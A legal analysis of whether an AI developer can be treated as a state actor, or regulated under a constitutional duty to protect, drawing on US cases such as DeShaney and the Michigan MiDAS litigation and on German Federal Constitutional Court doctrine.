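Crawford and Schultz's main legal support is *West v. Atkins* (1988), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that a private doctor treating prisoners under contract was a state actor. The state had a constitutional obligation to provide medical care and had delegated it to him. The prisoner could not go to another doctor, just as a benefits claimant cannot choose a different AI model from the one the government uses, however many companies sell them.

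The difficult step is showing that the vendor resembles the doctor more than the scalpel's manufacturer. Crawford and Schultz accept that a company supplying a mere tool, such as a word processor, is not a state actor. They argue that AI is different when it supplies the core logic or justification for a decision that an official used to make. They also think that making vendors liable for damages would give them more reason to prevent errors, let courts order the company that understands the system to repair it, and make evidence easier to get. When teachers in Houston challenged software that rated their performance, the vendor let a single expert inspect the code, on a company laptop at its office, with only pen and paper for notes.

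### The Michigan unemployment case

A court in Michigan applied much the same reasoning to real vendors. The state's unemployment agency had introduced a system called MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies in claimants' records and sent the claimants questionnaires. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software used logic trees that led to a finding of fraud if a claimant failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain answers. Many questionnaires never reached the claimants. Crawford and Schultz report more than 22,000 fraud determinations with an error rate of 93%.

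Claimants sued the companies that helped to build and run the system. One of them, SAS, replied that it was an independent contractor that had provided software. At an early stage, when the court had to assume the claimants' allegations were true, the judge ruled that the vendors could be state actors. He relied on their contracts, under which SAS had to test its fraud-detection software, correct defects and work with the state to improve it. Another vendor, CSG, had managerial authority over the project. The judge dismissed the claims against SAS and CSG under Michigan negligence and product liability law, leaving only the constitutional claim against them.

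After the parties had exchanged evidence, CSG and a third vendor, FAST, again argued that they were not state actors. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the same judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected that argument and found enough evidence that the companies had caused harm for the claims against them to continue. This ruling supports Crawford and Schultz better than the early ruling available to them in 2019, but it is one trial judge's view and does not bind other courts.

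The same opinion contains evidence that the agency had considerable control. Its director had the final say over forms and changes to the system, and she defended automatic fraud findings to federal officials, who said that an automated system could not lawfully make them. Yet *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that in 2023 a divided appeals court, though sharply critical of the system, held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury. If these officials are protected from paying damages, the vendor may be the only defendant that can compensate people wrongly accused of fraud. That strengthens the practical case for vendor liability, but it does not show that a vendor meets the legal test.

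### Objections to making vendors state actors

A government contract alone does not make a company a state actor. *Halleck* established this, and Bradley's *Smucker's Out of a Jam* (2023) describes a later case in which employees of a food company objected to a vaccine mandate it had adopted as a federal contractor under a presidential order. A unanimous appeals court held that being a federal contractor did not make the company a state actor.

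*Blum* creates a more serious difficulty. The Court attributed the decisions in that case to the private doctors who made them, even though the state supplied the form. Developer A supplies the model, but a public official decides, so by the same logic the decision belongs to the official. Crawford and Schultz concede something similar about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, because the judge remains free to disagree with it.

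They also exclude "general-purpose AI" from their proposal in a footnote. That exclusion matters more now than it did in 2019, when agencies mostly bought systems built for a single task. If the benefits agency buys access to the same model that Developer A sells to everyone else and writes its own instructions for assessing claims, even this argument for vendor liability doesn't cover the company. It might cover the company if Developer A trained a special version on the agency's past decisions and maintained that version for the agency.

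Finally, some of the argument concerns what would be desirable rather than what the cases hold. Crawford and Schultz think vendor liability is most justified where other regulation is weak, but acknowledge that earlier state-action rulings never explicitly considered this. Courts look at the vendor's relationship with the state, and a gap in AI regulation does not make that relationship closer.

### Developer A's three complainants

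The claimant has the strongest case, but the result depends on facts she does not yet have. She would need the contract, to see whether Developer A designed the criteria or has to test and correct the system. She would also need records of how often officials reject the model's recommendations and how long they spend on each file. Officials who reject one recommendation in five are probably making the decisions themselves, but if they reject one in a thousand and spend a minute on each file, she can argue that they are only signing off on the model's output.

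The Supreme Court's decision in *Lindke v. Freed* (2024) suggests also asking whether the developer had actual authority to act for the government. The case concerned a city manager who deleted comments from his Facebook page. As Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* explains, his deletions could be state action only if he had that authority. The case was about an official, so it applies to a vendor only by analogy, but a contract that let Developer A close claims without an official's approval would be powerful evidence for the claimant. If her claim against the company fails, she can still sue over the agency's own conduct, as the Arkansas and Idaho claimants did.

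The newspaper will very probably fail, because Developer A does not govern a town, officials did not order the cut-off, and the state does not run the company. Developer A may also argue that it has free-speech rights of its own, citing *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

The rival company's claim is even weaker. Building a model and keeping it in-house is not a traditional government function, and no official took part in the refusal. Winning on state action would not help the company much, because it would still need a constitutional right to use the model. A government agency that developed its own software would have no general constitutional duty to share it with a supplier's competitor.

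### The question that remains

If all three complainants fail to show state action, the constitution does not bind Developer A directly, but the government may still be able to regulate it. Huhn argues that the state action doctrine protects people's right to decide democratically what kind of society they want, including by making private parties follow constitutional principles. On this view, a legislature could require Developer A to give customers reasons and an appeal before cutting them off, as long as the law respected the company's own rights.

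Whether the legislature must pass such a law is a separate question, though *Blum* shows how easily the two are confused. The patients in that case sued state officials, and the order they won in the lower courts would have required New York to adopt regulations against the nursing homes' conduct, which is close to what supporters of a duty to protect want. The Supreme Court refused because the transfer decisions were not the state's. But a duty to protect does not depend on attributing private decisions to the state. The newspaper could accept that Developer A alone cut it off and still argue that the government broke its own duty by allowing it. In the United States, the main obstacle to that argument is *DeShaney*. Courts in some other countries also give constitutional rights horizontal effect, meaning that the rights influence relations between private parties, so the newspaper might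 do better there even against Developer A itself.

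## Looking for a duty to protect in United States constitutional law

Most federal cases on whether the Constitution requires government to protect people from private harm have involved family violence, and those claims failed. A claim about AI would have to succeed even though losing a software service is a far less serious harm and officials would know much less about it.

### A child the county knew about

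Joshua DeShaney lived with his father in Winnebago County, Wisconsin. According to Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), the county first heard in January 1982 that the father was hitting him. A year later a hospital treated the boy for multiple bruises, and a court briefly placed him in the hospital's custody. A county team decided it had too little evidence to keep him there, and he went back to his father. Over the following months a caseworker visited the home, noted suspicious injuries in her files and did nothing more. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, who was four, so badly that he fell into a coma and suffered permanent brain damage.

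Joshua and his mother sued the county and its social workers under section 1983. They relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Court ruled against them, six to three.

Rehnquist read the clause as a limit on what the state may do, and found no guarantee of a minimum level of safety in its wording. In his account, the framers wanted to protect people from the state, and left it to democratic politics to decide how far the state should protect them from each other. He reasoned that if the clause does not require a state to offer a protective service, a state cannot violate the clause by offering that service badly. In his view, the county's knowledge of the danger and its promises of help did not change this conclusion.

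He also had some sympathy for the social workers. If they had taken the boy away too soon, the father might have accused them of violating the same clause by intruding on his family. A regulator that owed the newspaper a duty of protection could similarly face a lawsuit from Developer A if it acted and from the newspaper if it did not.

Justice Brennan thought the Court should have started with what Wisconsin had done. The majority had instead asked whether the Constitution creates a general right to government services, which nobody in the case had claimed. State law channelled reports of child abuse to the county's social services department, so neighbours, hospital staff and police officers passed on what they knew and could consider their job done. When the department failed to act, nobody else stepped in. In Brennan's view, a state that displaces other sources of help and then withholds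 its own is responsible for the result. Justice Blackmun added that earlier cases allowed either answer, and that the majority had presented its choice as legally required.

Even Brennan's approach would do little for the newspaper now, because the government has not taken away the newspaper's other options. The newspaper can buy from another supplier, or sue Developer A for breach of contract if their terms allow. Its case would closely resemble the one Brennan addressed if the government set up an AI regulator, gave it sole authority over customers' complaints, barred private lawsuits and then let the regulator ignore the newspaper.

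### Whether the Constitution is purely negative

*The Negative Constitution* (Bandes, 1990) argues that courts use phrases such as "charter of negative liberties" to end discussion when they should be giving reasons. Courts also apply the idea inconsistently. The Sixth Amendment obliges the government to give an accused person a speedy public trial and the assistance of a lawyer. The Supreme Court has required states to provide trial transcripts to defendants too poor to buy them, and to let people who cannot afford the filing fee get divorced. Defenders of the conventional view explain these as exceptions, arguing, for instance, that in a criminal case the government has already acted against the defendant's liberty.

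Bandes also disputes the inference that a government with no duty to provide a service has no duty to provide it competently. Courts reject similar reasoning elsewhere. A city that need not have a fire service, for example, may not run one for white residents only, and the *DeShaney* majority acknowledged in a footnote that a state may not selectively deny protection to "disfavored minorities".

Like the guarantee of jury trial, these examples show that the Constitution sometimes requires the government to act. They give much weaker support to a duty to restrain Developer A, because in each of them the government had begun a prosecution, controlled the only route to something people needed, or treated people unequally. The newspaper would have a constitutional case if a state protected every newspaper from cut-offs except those serving one racial group, but not merely because the state protected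 no newspapers.

### When a statute orders the police to act

*DeShaney* did not decide whether Wisconsin's child protection statutes entitled Joshua to help, because his lawyers raised that argument too late for the Court to consider it. The U.S. Supreme Court later largely ruled out such arguments in *Town of Castle Rock, Colorado v. Gonzales* (2005).

Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. One evening in June 1999 he took their three daughters, aged 10, 9 and 7, without the advance arrangement that the order required. She contacted the police repeatedly from about 7:30 p.m., and they kept telling her to wait. She went to the station at 12:50 a.m., and the officer who took her report then went to dinner. At about 3:20 a.m. the husband arrived at the station and opened fire. Officers shot him dead and found the bodies of all three girls in his truck.

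Colorado law provided that officers "shall arrest" someone who violates a restraining order, or seek a warrant if an arrest is impractical. Gonzales argued that this wording gave her a property interest in having the police enforce her order, and that the town had deprived her of it without due process. She lost by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, pointed to a long tradition of police discretion, which had survived many laws that appeared to make arrest mandatory. He wrote that a legislature would have to be clearer than Colorado had been to remove that discretion, and that even a mandatory law might benefit Gonzales without giving her a personal right to enforcement. He also doubted that enforcement could be property, since it has no definite monetary value and would have helped her only indirectly, through action against someone else. The New York Times reported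 that Justices Stevens and Ginsburg dissented, arguing that removing police discretion was integral to how Colorado meant to deal with domestic violence.

Suppose a state passes a law under which a regulator "shall" order AI developers to reinstate customers they cut off without good reason. If the regulator ignores the newspaper, under *Castle Rock* it has probably violated no constitutional right. The newspaper might still sue under the statute or under the general law on agency inaction. A legislature could strengthen the newspaper's position by writing that the customer has a right to demand the order. In Hohfeld's terms, the regulator would then owe its duty to the customer, but Scalia's doubt about whether enforcement is property would remain.

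The benefits claimant does not have this problem, because the Supreme Court in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) recognised statutory welfare benefits as an entitlement.

### Custody and danger that the state creates

The Constitution does oblige the state to protect people it has locked up, because it has stopped them from looking after themselves. Rehnquist cited earlier rulings that prisoners must receive adequate medical care and that patients committed to institutions must be reasonably safe. None of the three complainants is in custody. The exception would matter if a prison used Developer A's model to decide which inmates could see a doctor, because the state would still owe those inmates adequate care.

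Lower courts derived a second exception from a single sentence in *DeShaney*. Rehnquist had remarked that the state played no part in creating the dangers Joshua faced and did nothing to make him more vulnerable to them. Most federal appeals courts have inferred that a state which does create or increase a danger may be liable for the harm, even if a private person inflicts it. Lawyers call this state-created danger. The Ninth Circuit's *Joseph Hall v. City of Portland* gives the version that applies in California and other western states. A plaintiff must prove three things:

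- an official's affirmative actions exposed the plaintiff to an "actual, particularized danger" that they would not otherwise have faced;
- the injury was foreseeable;
- the official was deliberately indifferent to the known danger.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, instead asks whether the official's conduct "shocks the conscience", and gives more leeway to officials who had to decide quickly. This distinction would favour a plaintiff in a case about AI policy, since officials usually spend months on a subsidy or a contract.

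An Indiana case shows what a successful claim looks like. *Brief in Opposition* (Landenwich, 2025), a Supreme Court filing for the victim's family, describes how the police officer Te'Juan Johnson persuaded a violent husband to go to hospital by agreeing that he could leave when he liked. Johnson then told the wife, Amylyn Slaymaker, that the hospital would hold her husband for 24 hours. It discharged him after about two hours. She had gone home believing she was safe, and he shot her there in her sleep. The Seventh Circuit allowed the claim against Johnson to proceed because his false assurance had exposed her to a risk she would have avoided if she had known the truth.

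Plaintiffs usually fail when the danger is more widespread. In June 2020, Seattle's police abandoned a station during protests and largely stopped policing several blocks around it. A 19-year-old man was among those shot dead there, and his mother sued the city. Justia's *Donnitta Sinclair v. City of Seattle* (2023) reports that the Ninth Circuit accepted her claims that the city had helped to create the danger and had been deliberately indifferent to it. She still lost, because the danger threatened everyone in the area rather than her son in particular.

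A restaurant and the owner of an apartment building sued over the same events. In *3Pak LLC v. City of Seattle*, Judge McKeown (2026) rejected their claim in May because they had lost only money and property. Every earlier claim of this kind in her court, successful or not, had involved bodily harm, and she found no case in any other circuit that extended the doctrine to lost profits. She noted that state nuisance law might still give the businesses a remedy. Her ruling would also bar a claim by the newspaper or the rival company in the western states, since both have lost only money and access.

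### Courts that refuse to recognise the exception

The Supreme Court has never adopted the state-created danger doctrine, and lawyers disagree about how many appeals courts have. Landenwich counted eleven that recognise it and described their standards as consistent. Writing for Johnson's estate in *Petitioner's Reply Brief*, Savrin, Buechner and Kivetz (2025) replied that the Eleventh Circuit had abandoned its version in 1999 and now recognises a duty to protect only people in custody. They quote that court saying so fairly plainly, and they seem to be right about this.

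Landenwich also argued that the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had merely left the matter undecided. That changed in 2025, when the court refused to recognise the doctrine in *Sims v. Dallas Independent School District*, a suit brought by the sons of a teacher who died after a student assaulted her. The judges found the doctrine ill-defined and without deep roots in American history and tradition. Some judges elsewhere agree, including one in the Ninth Circuit who wrote in a separate opinion in 2023 that the doctrine has no support in the Constitution's text, its history or Supreme Court precedent.

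Johnson's estate asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, but the Court declined to take the case on 6 October 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Estate of Te'Juan Johnson v. Rakes* (2025). The refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision. For now, whether a state can violate the Constitution by creating a danger depends partly on where the victim lives. Anyone who bases an AI claim on the doctrine risks giving the Court a reason to abolish it.

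### Subsidies, contracts and preemption

Governments offer AI developers tax breaks for data centres, buy access to their models, and sometimes propose preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. Each of these is an affirmative act, so a complainant could try to argue that the government helped create the power it now declines to restrain.

The Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026) is in practice a discouraging precedent, although the judges marked it as non-precedential. Twenty-two children and young adults challenged three presidential orders that promoted fossil fuels. ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), a summary of the case, lists state-created danger among their arguments. As the plaintiffs' lawyers at Public Justice point out, the trial judge had found that climate change and exposure to fossil fuels amounted to a "children's health emergency". The plaintiffs lost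 because they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, so there was no ruling on the danger.

The appeals judges found the link between the orders and the harm too speculative. Agencies weigh many considerations when they act and could have taken the same steps under other laws, so an injunction might not have prevented the harm. Enforcing one would also have put a single trial court in charge of national energy policy.

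A challenge to a subsidy for Developer A would meet the same difficulty. If a state gave the company $1 billion towards a data centre and the company later cut off the newspaper, the newspaper would have to show that Developer A could not have found the money elsewhere, that the data centre gave the company the power to act as it did, and that officials knew of a danger to this particular newspaper. Even if the newspaper proved all of that, its claim would fail under the Ninth Circuit's rule on economic loss.

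Contracts are a more plausible route because they can connect officials to a particular person's injury. Suppose the benefits agency uses Developer A's model to set hours of home care, and a claimant's doctor warns officials that the latest cut will leave her unable to eat or wash safely. If they keep the cut and she is seriously harmed, she can point to an official act, a known individual, a foreseeable bodily injury and perhaps deliberate indifference. But she hardly needs the doctrine there, since the agency itself cut her care. The doctrine would matter more if the contract had enabled Developer A itself to harm her, for example by leaking her address to a violent former partner after officials had ignored warnings that this could happen.

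Preemption is the hardest of the three to assess. Suppose a state gives customers a right to appeal when an AI developer cuts them off, and Congress overrides that law without replacing it. The newspaper would lose protection it had, which is close to what Brennan condemned. The remedy is also simpler than in *Lighthiser*, because striking down the federal statute would revive the state law without the court having to supervise anyone.

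The newspaper would still probably lose, because the override endangers every customer in the state rather than the newspaper in particular, and the newspaper's loss is economic. It also could not use section 1983 against Congress or federal officials, who do not act under a state's authority. A court might add that Congress had only returned the newspaper to its position before the state acted, much as Rehnquist said of the county's decision to return Joshua to his father. If that reasoning is right, a legislature never creates a danger by repealing a protection, even if many people have come to rely on it.

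### A duty on legislators to prevent oligarchy

*DeShaney* left protection against private harm to democratic politics, so it did not decide what the Constitution might require of politicians. In *The Anti-Oligarchy Constitution* (2022), the law professors Joseph Fishkin and William Forbath argue that for much of American history, reformers believed the Constitution gave elected legislators an affirmative duty to stop wealth and power from concentrating in a few hands.

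Fishkin and Forbath argue that if a small group controls what everyone else needs to earn a living, it will sooner or later control the government too, whatever the election laws provide. They conclude that a constitution that establishes a republic must require its lawmakers to prevent such control. They find versions of this reasoning in President Jackson's attack on the Bank of the United States in the 1830s, in the Reconstruction-era campaign to break the power of former slaveholders, in the Populists' case against the railroads, and in Franklin Roosevelt's denunciation of "economic royalists" in 1936. In their account, the tradition faded after the Second World War because Americans came to think of the Constitution as something that only courts apply.

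The best textual support for a duty to protect is the Guarantee Clause in Article IV, under which the United States "shall guarantee to every State in this Union a Republican Form of Government". This is an explicit affirmative duty. After the Civil War, Senator Charles Sumner called the clause a sleeping giant, and Republicans in Congress relied on it when they rebuilt the governments of the defeated states.

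The argument works best for the kind of power Cotra fears, where police and armed forces come to depend on one company's AI systems. A state whose officials could not enforce its laws without Developer A's consent would have a republican government mostly in name. The argument is also useful long before that point. If the company's lobbyists tell a legislator that the Constitution protects their client from regulation, she can answer that it also gives her a responsibility to limit private power.

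The usual reply is that no court will enforce the Guarantee Clause. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), rival governments claimed to rule Rhode Island, and the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide which was legitimate. In 1912 a telephone company invoked the clause against a tax that Oregon's voters had adopted by ballot measure, arguing that direct lawmaking was not republican. The Court again refused to decide. It suggested in *New York v. United States* (1992) that some claims under the clause might be justiciable, but in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) it repeated the general rule that they are not. That rule would defeat a lawsuit, but it does little to weaken Fishkin and Forbath's argument, because the duty they describe falls primarily on legislators.

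The historical objection is stronger. Jackson was attacking a bank that the federal government had chartered, and he argued that Congress had exceeded its powers by chartering it. His example supports a duty to stop granting privileges at least as well as a duty to restrain companies that succeed without them. The reformers' opponents read the same Constitution as protecting property and contract, and for decades they persuaded the courts. Fishkin and Forbath describe these battles themselves. They show convincingly that many Americans claimed such a duty, but a long tradition of claiming it does not prove that the Constitution imposes it. The text is also a problem, because the clause guarantees the states a form of government and does not mention private wealth.

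The duty is also vague about what Congress must do. Two members could both accept it and disagree about whether to break up Developer A, regulate its prices or fund its competitors, and nothing in the tradition shows whether a 45% market share is enough to trigger it. This vagueness does not mean that there is no duty, since a Congress that repealed every antitrust law while one company took over the state's essential functions would be in breach on any reading. But the duty gives little help in disputed cases, because a Congress that has antitrust laws and is still arguing about AI is not clearly in breach.

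### State constitutions that ban monopolies

Several state constitutions address private economic power much more directly. The Texas constitution declares that monopolies are "contrary to the genius of a free government" and "shall never be allowed". The constitutions of Washington (1889) and Arizona (1912) ban "monopolies and trusts" and forbid companies from combining to fix prices or limit production. Both also instruct the legislature to pass laws enforcing the ban with adequate penalties.

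Unlike the federal Bill of Rights, the Washington and Arizona clauses expressly apply to private companies and state what the legislature "shall" do. A plaintiff therefore does not have to show state action, and the legislature has the kind of affirmative duty the complainants have been looking for.

Courts have applied the clauses differently. In Texas, judges applied the ban to privileges granted by government. In *City of Brenham v. Brenham Water Company* (1887), the state's supreme court refused to uphold an exclusive long-term contract to supply a city with water. On that reading, the clause restrains the state. It would help Developer A's rivals if Texas promised Developer A all the state's AI business for 25 years, but not if Developer A grew large without such help. Arizona's courts have accepted regulated monopoly as the state's policy for water and electricity, so they have not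 treated the word "never" in the state's clause as an absolute ban.

Washington's supreme court has gone furthest in protecting a competitor. In *Group Health Cooperative v. King County Medical Society* (1951), an association of doctors had shut out physicians who worked for a cooperative health plan. The court ordered the association to stop, relying partly on the constitutional ban. The rival company could cite that case against Developer A, but it would have to explain why one firm's refusal to share its own model resembles a campaign by many doctors to exclude a competitor. It would also have to show that a company with 45% of sales and four competitors is a monopoly.

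Enforcing the duty against the legislature is much harder, though Washington State is an exception. Its constitution makes education the state's "paramount duty", and in *McCleary v. State* (2012) the state supreme court found that the legislature was underfunding schools. The court held the state in contempt in 2014 and fined it $100,000 a day from August 2015 until 2018, when the court accepted that the state had complied.

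A plaintiff who wanted similar treatment for the monopoly clause would face the objection that the legislature has already acted. Washington has prohibited monopolisation by statute since 1961, and Arizona has had its present antitrust act since 1974. The plaintiff would therefore have to prove that these laws are inadequate against AI developers, which would require a way to measure adequacy. In *McCleary* the court could compare the state's spending with the cost of the legislature's own programme of basic education, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much competition in AI the constitution requires.

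## Looking for a duty to protect in other constitutions

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has been working out since the 1970s how much protection a constitution requires. Unlike the majority in *DeShaney*, it accepts that a constitution can oblige the state to protect people from one another. But it gives the legislature so much freedom in choosing how to do so that claimants usually lose.

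### How rights came to influence private disputes

In 1950 Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. Two film companies sued him under a civil code provision on harming others in ways "contrary to good morals". According to the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, a Hamburg court ordered him in November 1951 to stop urging cinemas and the public to shun the film, or face a fine or imprisonment. Lüth argued that the order violated his right to free expression.

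The Court agreed with him in January 1958. According to *Stadium Bans*, a legal podcast episode by Jurafuchs, German law has since treated fundamental rights as both protections against the state and objective values that apply to all areas of law. Judges must therefore consider free expression when they decide what a phrase like "good morals" means in a private dispute. Lawyers call this indirect horizontal effect. The film companies had no constitutional duties of their own, but the Hamburg judges did, because they were part of the state.

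### From values to a duty to protect

The Court went further in February 1975, when it struck down a law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. It reasoned that if life is an objective value, the state must protect it from other people as well as refrain from killing. In this case, that included protecting the fetus from the pregnant woman's decision. If nothing else would protect life effectively, the legislature might have to use the criminal law.

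This left open how much protection was enough. In a second abortion judgment, in 1993, the Court adopted a minimum standard that German lawyers call the ban on insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*). The legislature chooses how to provide protection, but its measures must be adequate, effective and based on careful fact-finding. On that basis, the Court let the legislature rely on compulsory counselling instead of punishment for abortions in early pregnancy.

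German law already banned excessive interference with rights, and the legislature now also has to provide a minimum level of protection for them. A statute on Developer A would have to protect the newspaper adequately without restricting the company more than necessary.

### The test and how rarely claimants pass it

The Court gave its fullest recent statement of the test in March 2021, in a challenge to Germany's climate legislation by people living in Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal. They argued that a 55% cut in emissions by 2030, compared with 1990, was too small. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that the rights to life, health and property oblige the state to protect people against the risks of climate change. It will find a breach of such a duty only in one of these situations:

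- the state has taken no precautionary measures at all;
- its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the required goal;
- its measures fall significantly short of that goal.

The climate law passed this test because it aimed to reach climate neutrality by 2050. A plan that did not aim for neutrality at all would have been manifestly unsuitable.

The complainants living in Germany still won, on a different ground. The law allowed such high emissions before 2030 that the state might later have to restrict people's freedom drastically to make up for them. It would be hard to argue in the same way that lax AI rules now will make harsh ones unavoidable later. The Court relied on a separate constitutional clause about the environment and on a limited carbon budget, in which each tonne emitted now leaves less to emit later, and private power over AI has no comparable budget.

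*Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, a commentary on the decision, describes the Court's earlier case law on the duty to protect as very restrictive. In 1977, for example, the Court refused to order the government to release imprisoned terrorists in exchange for the kidnapped industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer, whose captors then killed him. The Court accepted that the state had a duty to protect his life but left the choice of means to the government.

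In December 2021, the Court upheld a claim by disabled people who feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care beds ran out during the pandemic. Parliament had made no rules to prevent this, and the Court held that it had a duty to do so without delay. Parliament passed a law in 2022, but in 2025 the Court struck down its main provisions because the federal legislature had lacked the power to enact them. The 2021 ruling had not settled which legislature had to make the rules.

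German law is more generous than American law in two respects. The mother who sued Seattle lost because the danger threatened everyone in the area, but the German court allowed the climate complaints even though climate change affects almost everyone. The German duty also covers future risks, especially where the damage would be irreversible. Someone who feared that Developer A's in-house model could disable hospital computers would not have to wait for an attack before filing a complaint.

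In June 2021, the Court decided a related case about software flaws that the police might keep secret to use for surveillance. It held that the state must help protect computer systems from attacks by third parties, and that the law must address the conflict between closing such flaws and exploiting them. The complainants lost because they had not shown in enough detail that existing rules were inadequate. Anyone who brought a similar case over the cryptographic weaknesses that AI developers found in 2026 would need to show in detail what current law fails to cover.

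The rival company has less to gain from the duty. In the climate case, some complainants also said that a changing climate would stop them running a family farm or hotel. The Court did not let them pursue a claim based on occupational freedom, because it saw no possible duty beyond the protection of tangible property. A company that wants access to someone else's model is asking for more than that protection. The newspaper can invoke free expression, but it would have to prove that Germany's existing competition and media laws are badly inadequate. The benefits claimant can again challenge the agency directly.

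### A duty to prevent dominant power over opinion

The Court has demanded much more from legislatures on broadcasting. The Federal Constitutional Court (1961) required laws that gave all relevant groups a say in programming. The Court later had to decide whether private television and radio needed such laws too.

The government of Saarland refused a broadcasting licence to Freie Rundfunk AG, which had sought one since 1967, according to *Drittes Rundfunk-Urteil*, a summary from Germany's federal civic education agency (bpb). In the *Third Broadcasting Case* (1981), the Federal Constitutional Court held that keeping the state out of broadcasting was not enough to make it free. The constitution also required a "positive order", meaning laws that ensure the range of opinions in society is heard on air. The legislature could not leave this to market forces. It also had to settle the essential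 rules itself, and Saarland's had left too much to the government's discretion. The Court struck down the state's rules for private German-language broadcasting.

The Federal Constitutional Court made the duty to prevent concentrated power explicit in its *Fourth Broadcasting Case* (1986). More than 200 members of the federal parliament had challenged Lower Saxony's broadcasting law. The Court upheld most of the law but said that the legislature was "constitutionally obliged" to act against predominant power over opinion. It warned that such power could arise through mergers, one company offering several channels, or hidden influence. It saw an equal and perhaps greater danger when newspaper publishers moved into broadcasting, since many had local monopolies.

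The Court then checked the law against this duty in detail. Lower Saxony limited each company to one general television channel and one general radio channel but allowed any number of specialised channels. The Court told the legislature to close that gap, and wanted stronger safeguards in case a single company controlled all private programming. The European Court of Human Rights later took a related approach to television in *Centro Europa 7*.

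The 1986 judgment shows how a court can enforce a duty whose goal nobody can measure precisely. The judges conceded that balanced plurality of opinion has no exact definition. They required only a basic standard that rules out serious and provable failures, such as one company gaining highly one-sided influence over public opinion. They also wanted legislatures to oppose concentration early, because mistakes are hard to reverse. Cotra makes a similar argument about AI companies, although she fears a company's power over the state more than its influence on opinion.

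### How much of this reasoning depends on broadcasting

Several of the Court's reasons applied only to broadcasting as it was then. Frequencies were scarce and television was extremely expensive to produce. In 1986, the Court cited a widespread view that advertising could support only two or three private general channels nationwide. Germany also had public broadcasters that reached nearly everyone, so the Court could tolerate some imbalance in private programming. And the constitution specifically names broadcasting when it guarantees the freedom to report.

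The Court said in 1981 that legislation would be needed even after the shortage of frequencies ended, because competition might not produce a full range of opinion and a few owners might gain too much influence. Both concerns could apply to AI models that millions of people consult about politics.

But the Court distinguished broadcasting from the press, where a rough balance had developed over time that the law could simply maintain. A court would have to decide whether an AI service is more like broadcasting or the press. Developer A and four competitors sell access, and open-weight models are also available, so the comparison with the press is plausible. It would be less plausible if most people relied on one assistant for news.

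The broadcasting cases also address a different problem from the newspaper's. They concern a company's influence over what the public hears, whereas the newspaper has lost a tool it uses to produce its journalism but can still reach its readers. The cases would be more useful if Developer A's assistant answered millions of questions about an election and consistently favoured one party.

Even then, the remedy might not involve competition policy. In 1986 the Court noted that federal antitrust law did not cover a publisher's expansion into broadcasting, but it left undecided whether the constitution required the federal legislature to fill that gap.

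### The stadium ban and the newspaper

Horizontal effect offers a more direct route for the newspaper, which can ask a civil court to review Developer A's decision without waiting for new legislation. In the leading modern case, a 16-year-old Bayern Munich fan attended a 2006 match in Duisburg, after which fans fought and damaged property. Police detained about 50 people, including him, to identify them. The Duisburg club then banned him from stadiums throughout Germany until June 2008. When prosecutors dropped the case, the club kept the ban in place without hearing him.

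The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) starts from the rule that people may generally choose whom they contract with, and that the constitution does not require them to treat everyone equally. The Court made an exception in this case because the clubs had opened their matches to a large public without distinguishing between individuals, and because exclusion considerably affected a person's ability to take part in social life. The clubs therefore needed a factual reason to exclude someone. In principle, they also had to hear the person first and give reasons on request, so that the person could challenge the ban. The Court added that a monopoly or a position of structural advantage might create similar responsibilities.

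The fan lost anyway. The civil courts had found that he knowingly spent time with a violent group, which gave the club an adequate reason to expect further trouble, and he had been able to answer the allegations in court. The Federal Constitutional Court intervenes in such assessments only if civil judges have fundamentally misunderstood a right.

The newspaper has a reasonable initial argument under this test. Developer A sells its service to the general public, and the newspaper can argue that losing the service impairs its role in public debate. The argument is weaker than in the football case because that ban covered every stadium, the clubs having authorised one another to impose nationwide bans, while Developer A can exclude the newspaper only from its own service. The newspaper's case would be much stronger if all five suppliers shared a blacklist, or if switching really would take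 it a year.

Developer A could also win by proving a good reason, for instance that someone at the newspaper had used the model to break into computers. A court that applied the stadium test would probably reject mere dislike of the newspaper's coverage as a reason.

Other decisions support applying the test to technology companies. In a 2019 case about old articles in an online press archive, the Federal Constitutional Court said that a private company's obligations may come close to or even equal the state's if the company holds a dominant position or provides the framework for public communication. The same year, the Court ordered Facebook to restore a small far-right party's access to its page before the European election. The order was temporary, and the Court left open how far fundamental rights bind social networks. It indicated that the answer might depend on factors such as market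 dominance and how much users rely on the platform.

In 2021 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, applied similar reasoning to Facebook. It held that Facebook's standard terms for removing posts and blocking accounts were invalid because they did not guarantee users notice, reasons, a chance to respond and then a new decision. The newspaper could ask for the same treatment. But if it had individually negotiated its contract with Developer A, the developer could reply that the two sides had freely settled their obligations and that a court should not add to them.

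### Extending the doctrines to AI

Much of the German-language scholarship applies these doctrines to online platforms, so it extends to AI models only by analogy. Klausa (2025) argues in *Mediendemokratie in guter Verfassung* that the constitution obliges the state to regulate the digital intermediaries that distribute news and opinion. He rejects the special theory behind the broadcasting cases, under which broadcasters' freedom exists mainly to serve public debate. He relies instead on the general duty to protect, which avoids having to prove that a new technology is a kind of broadcasting. But he limits intermediaries to services that spread other people's content, a description that fits a search engine better than a model that writes its own answers.

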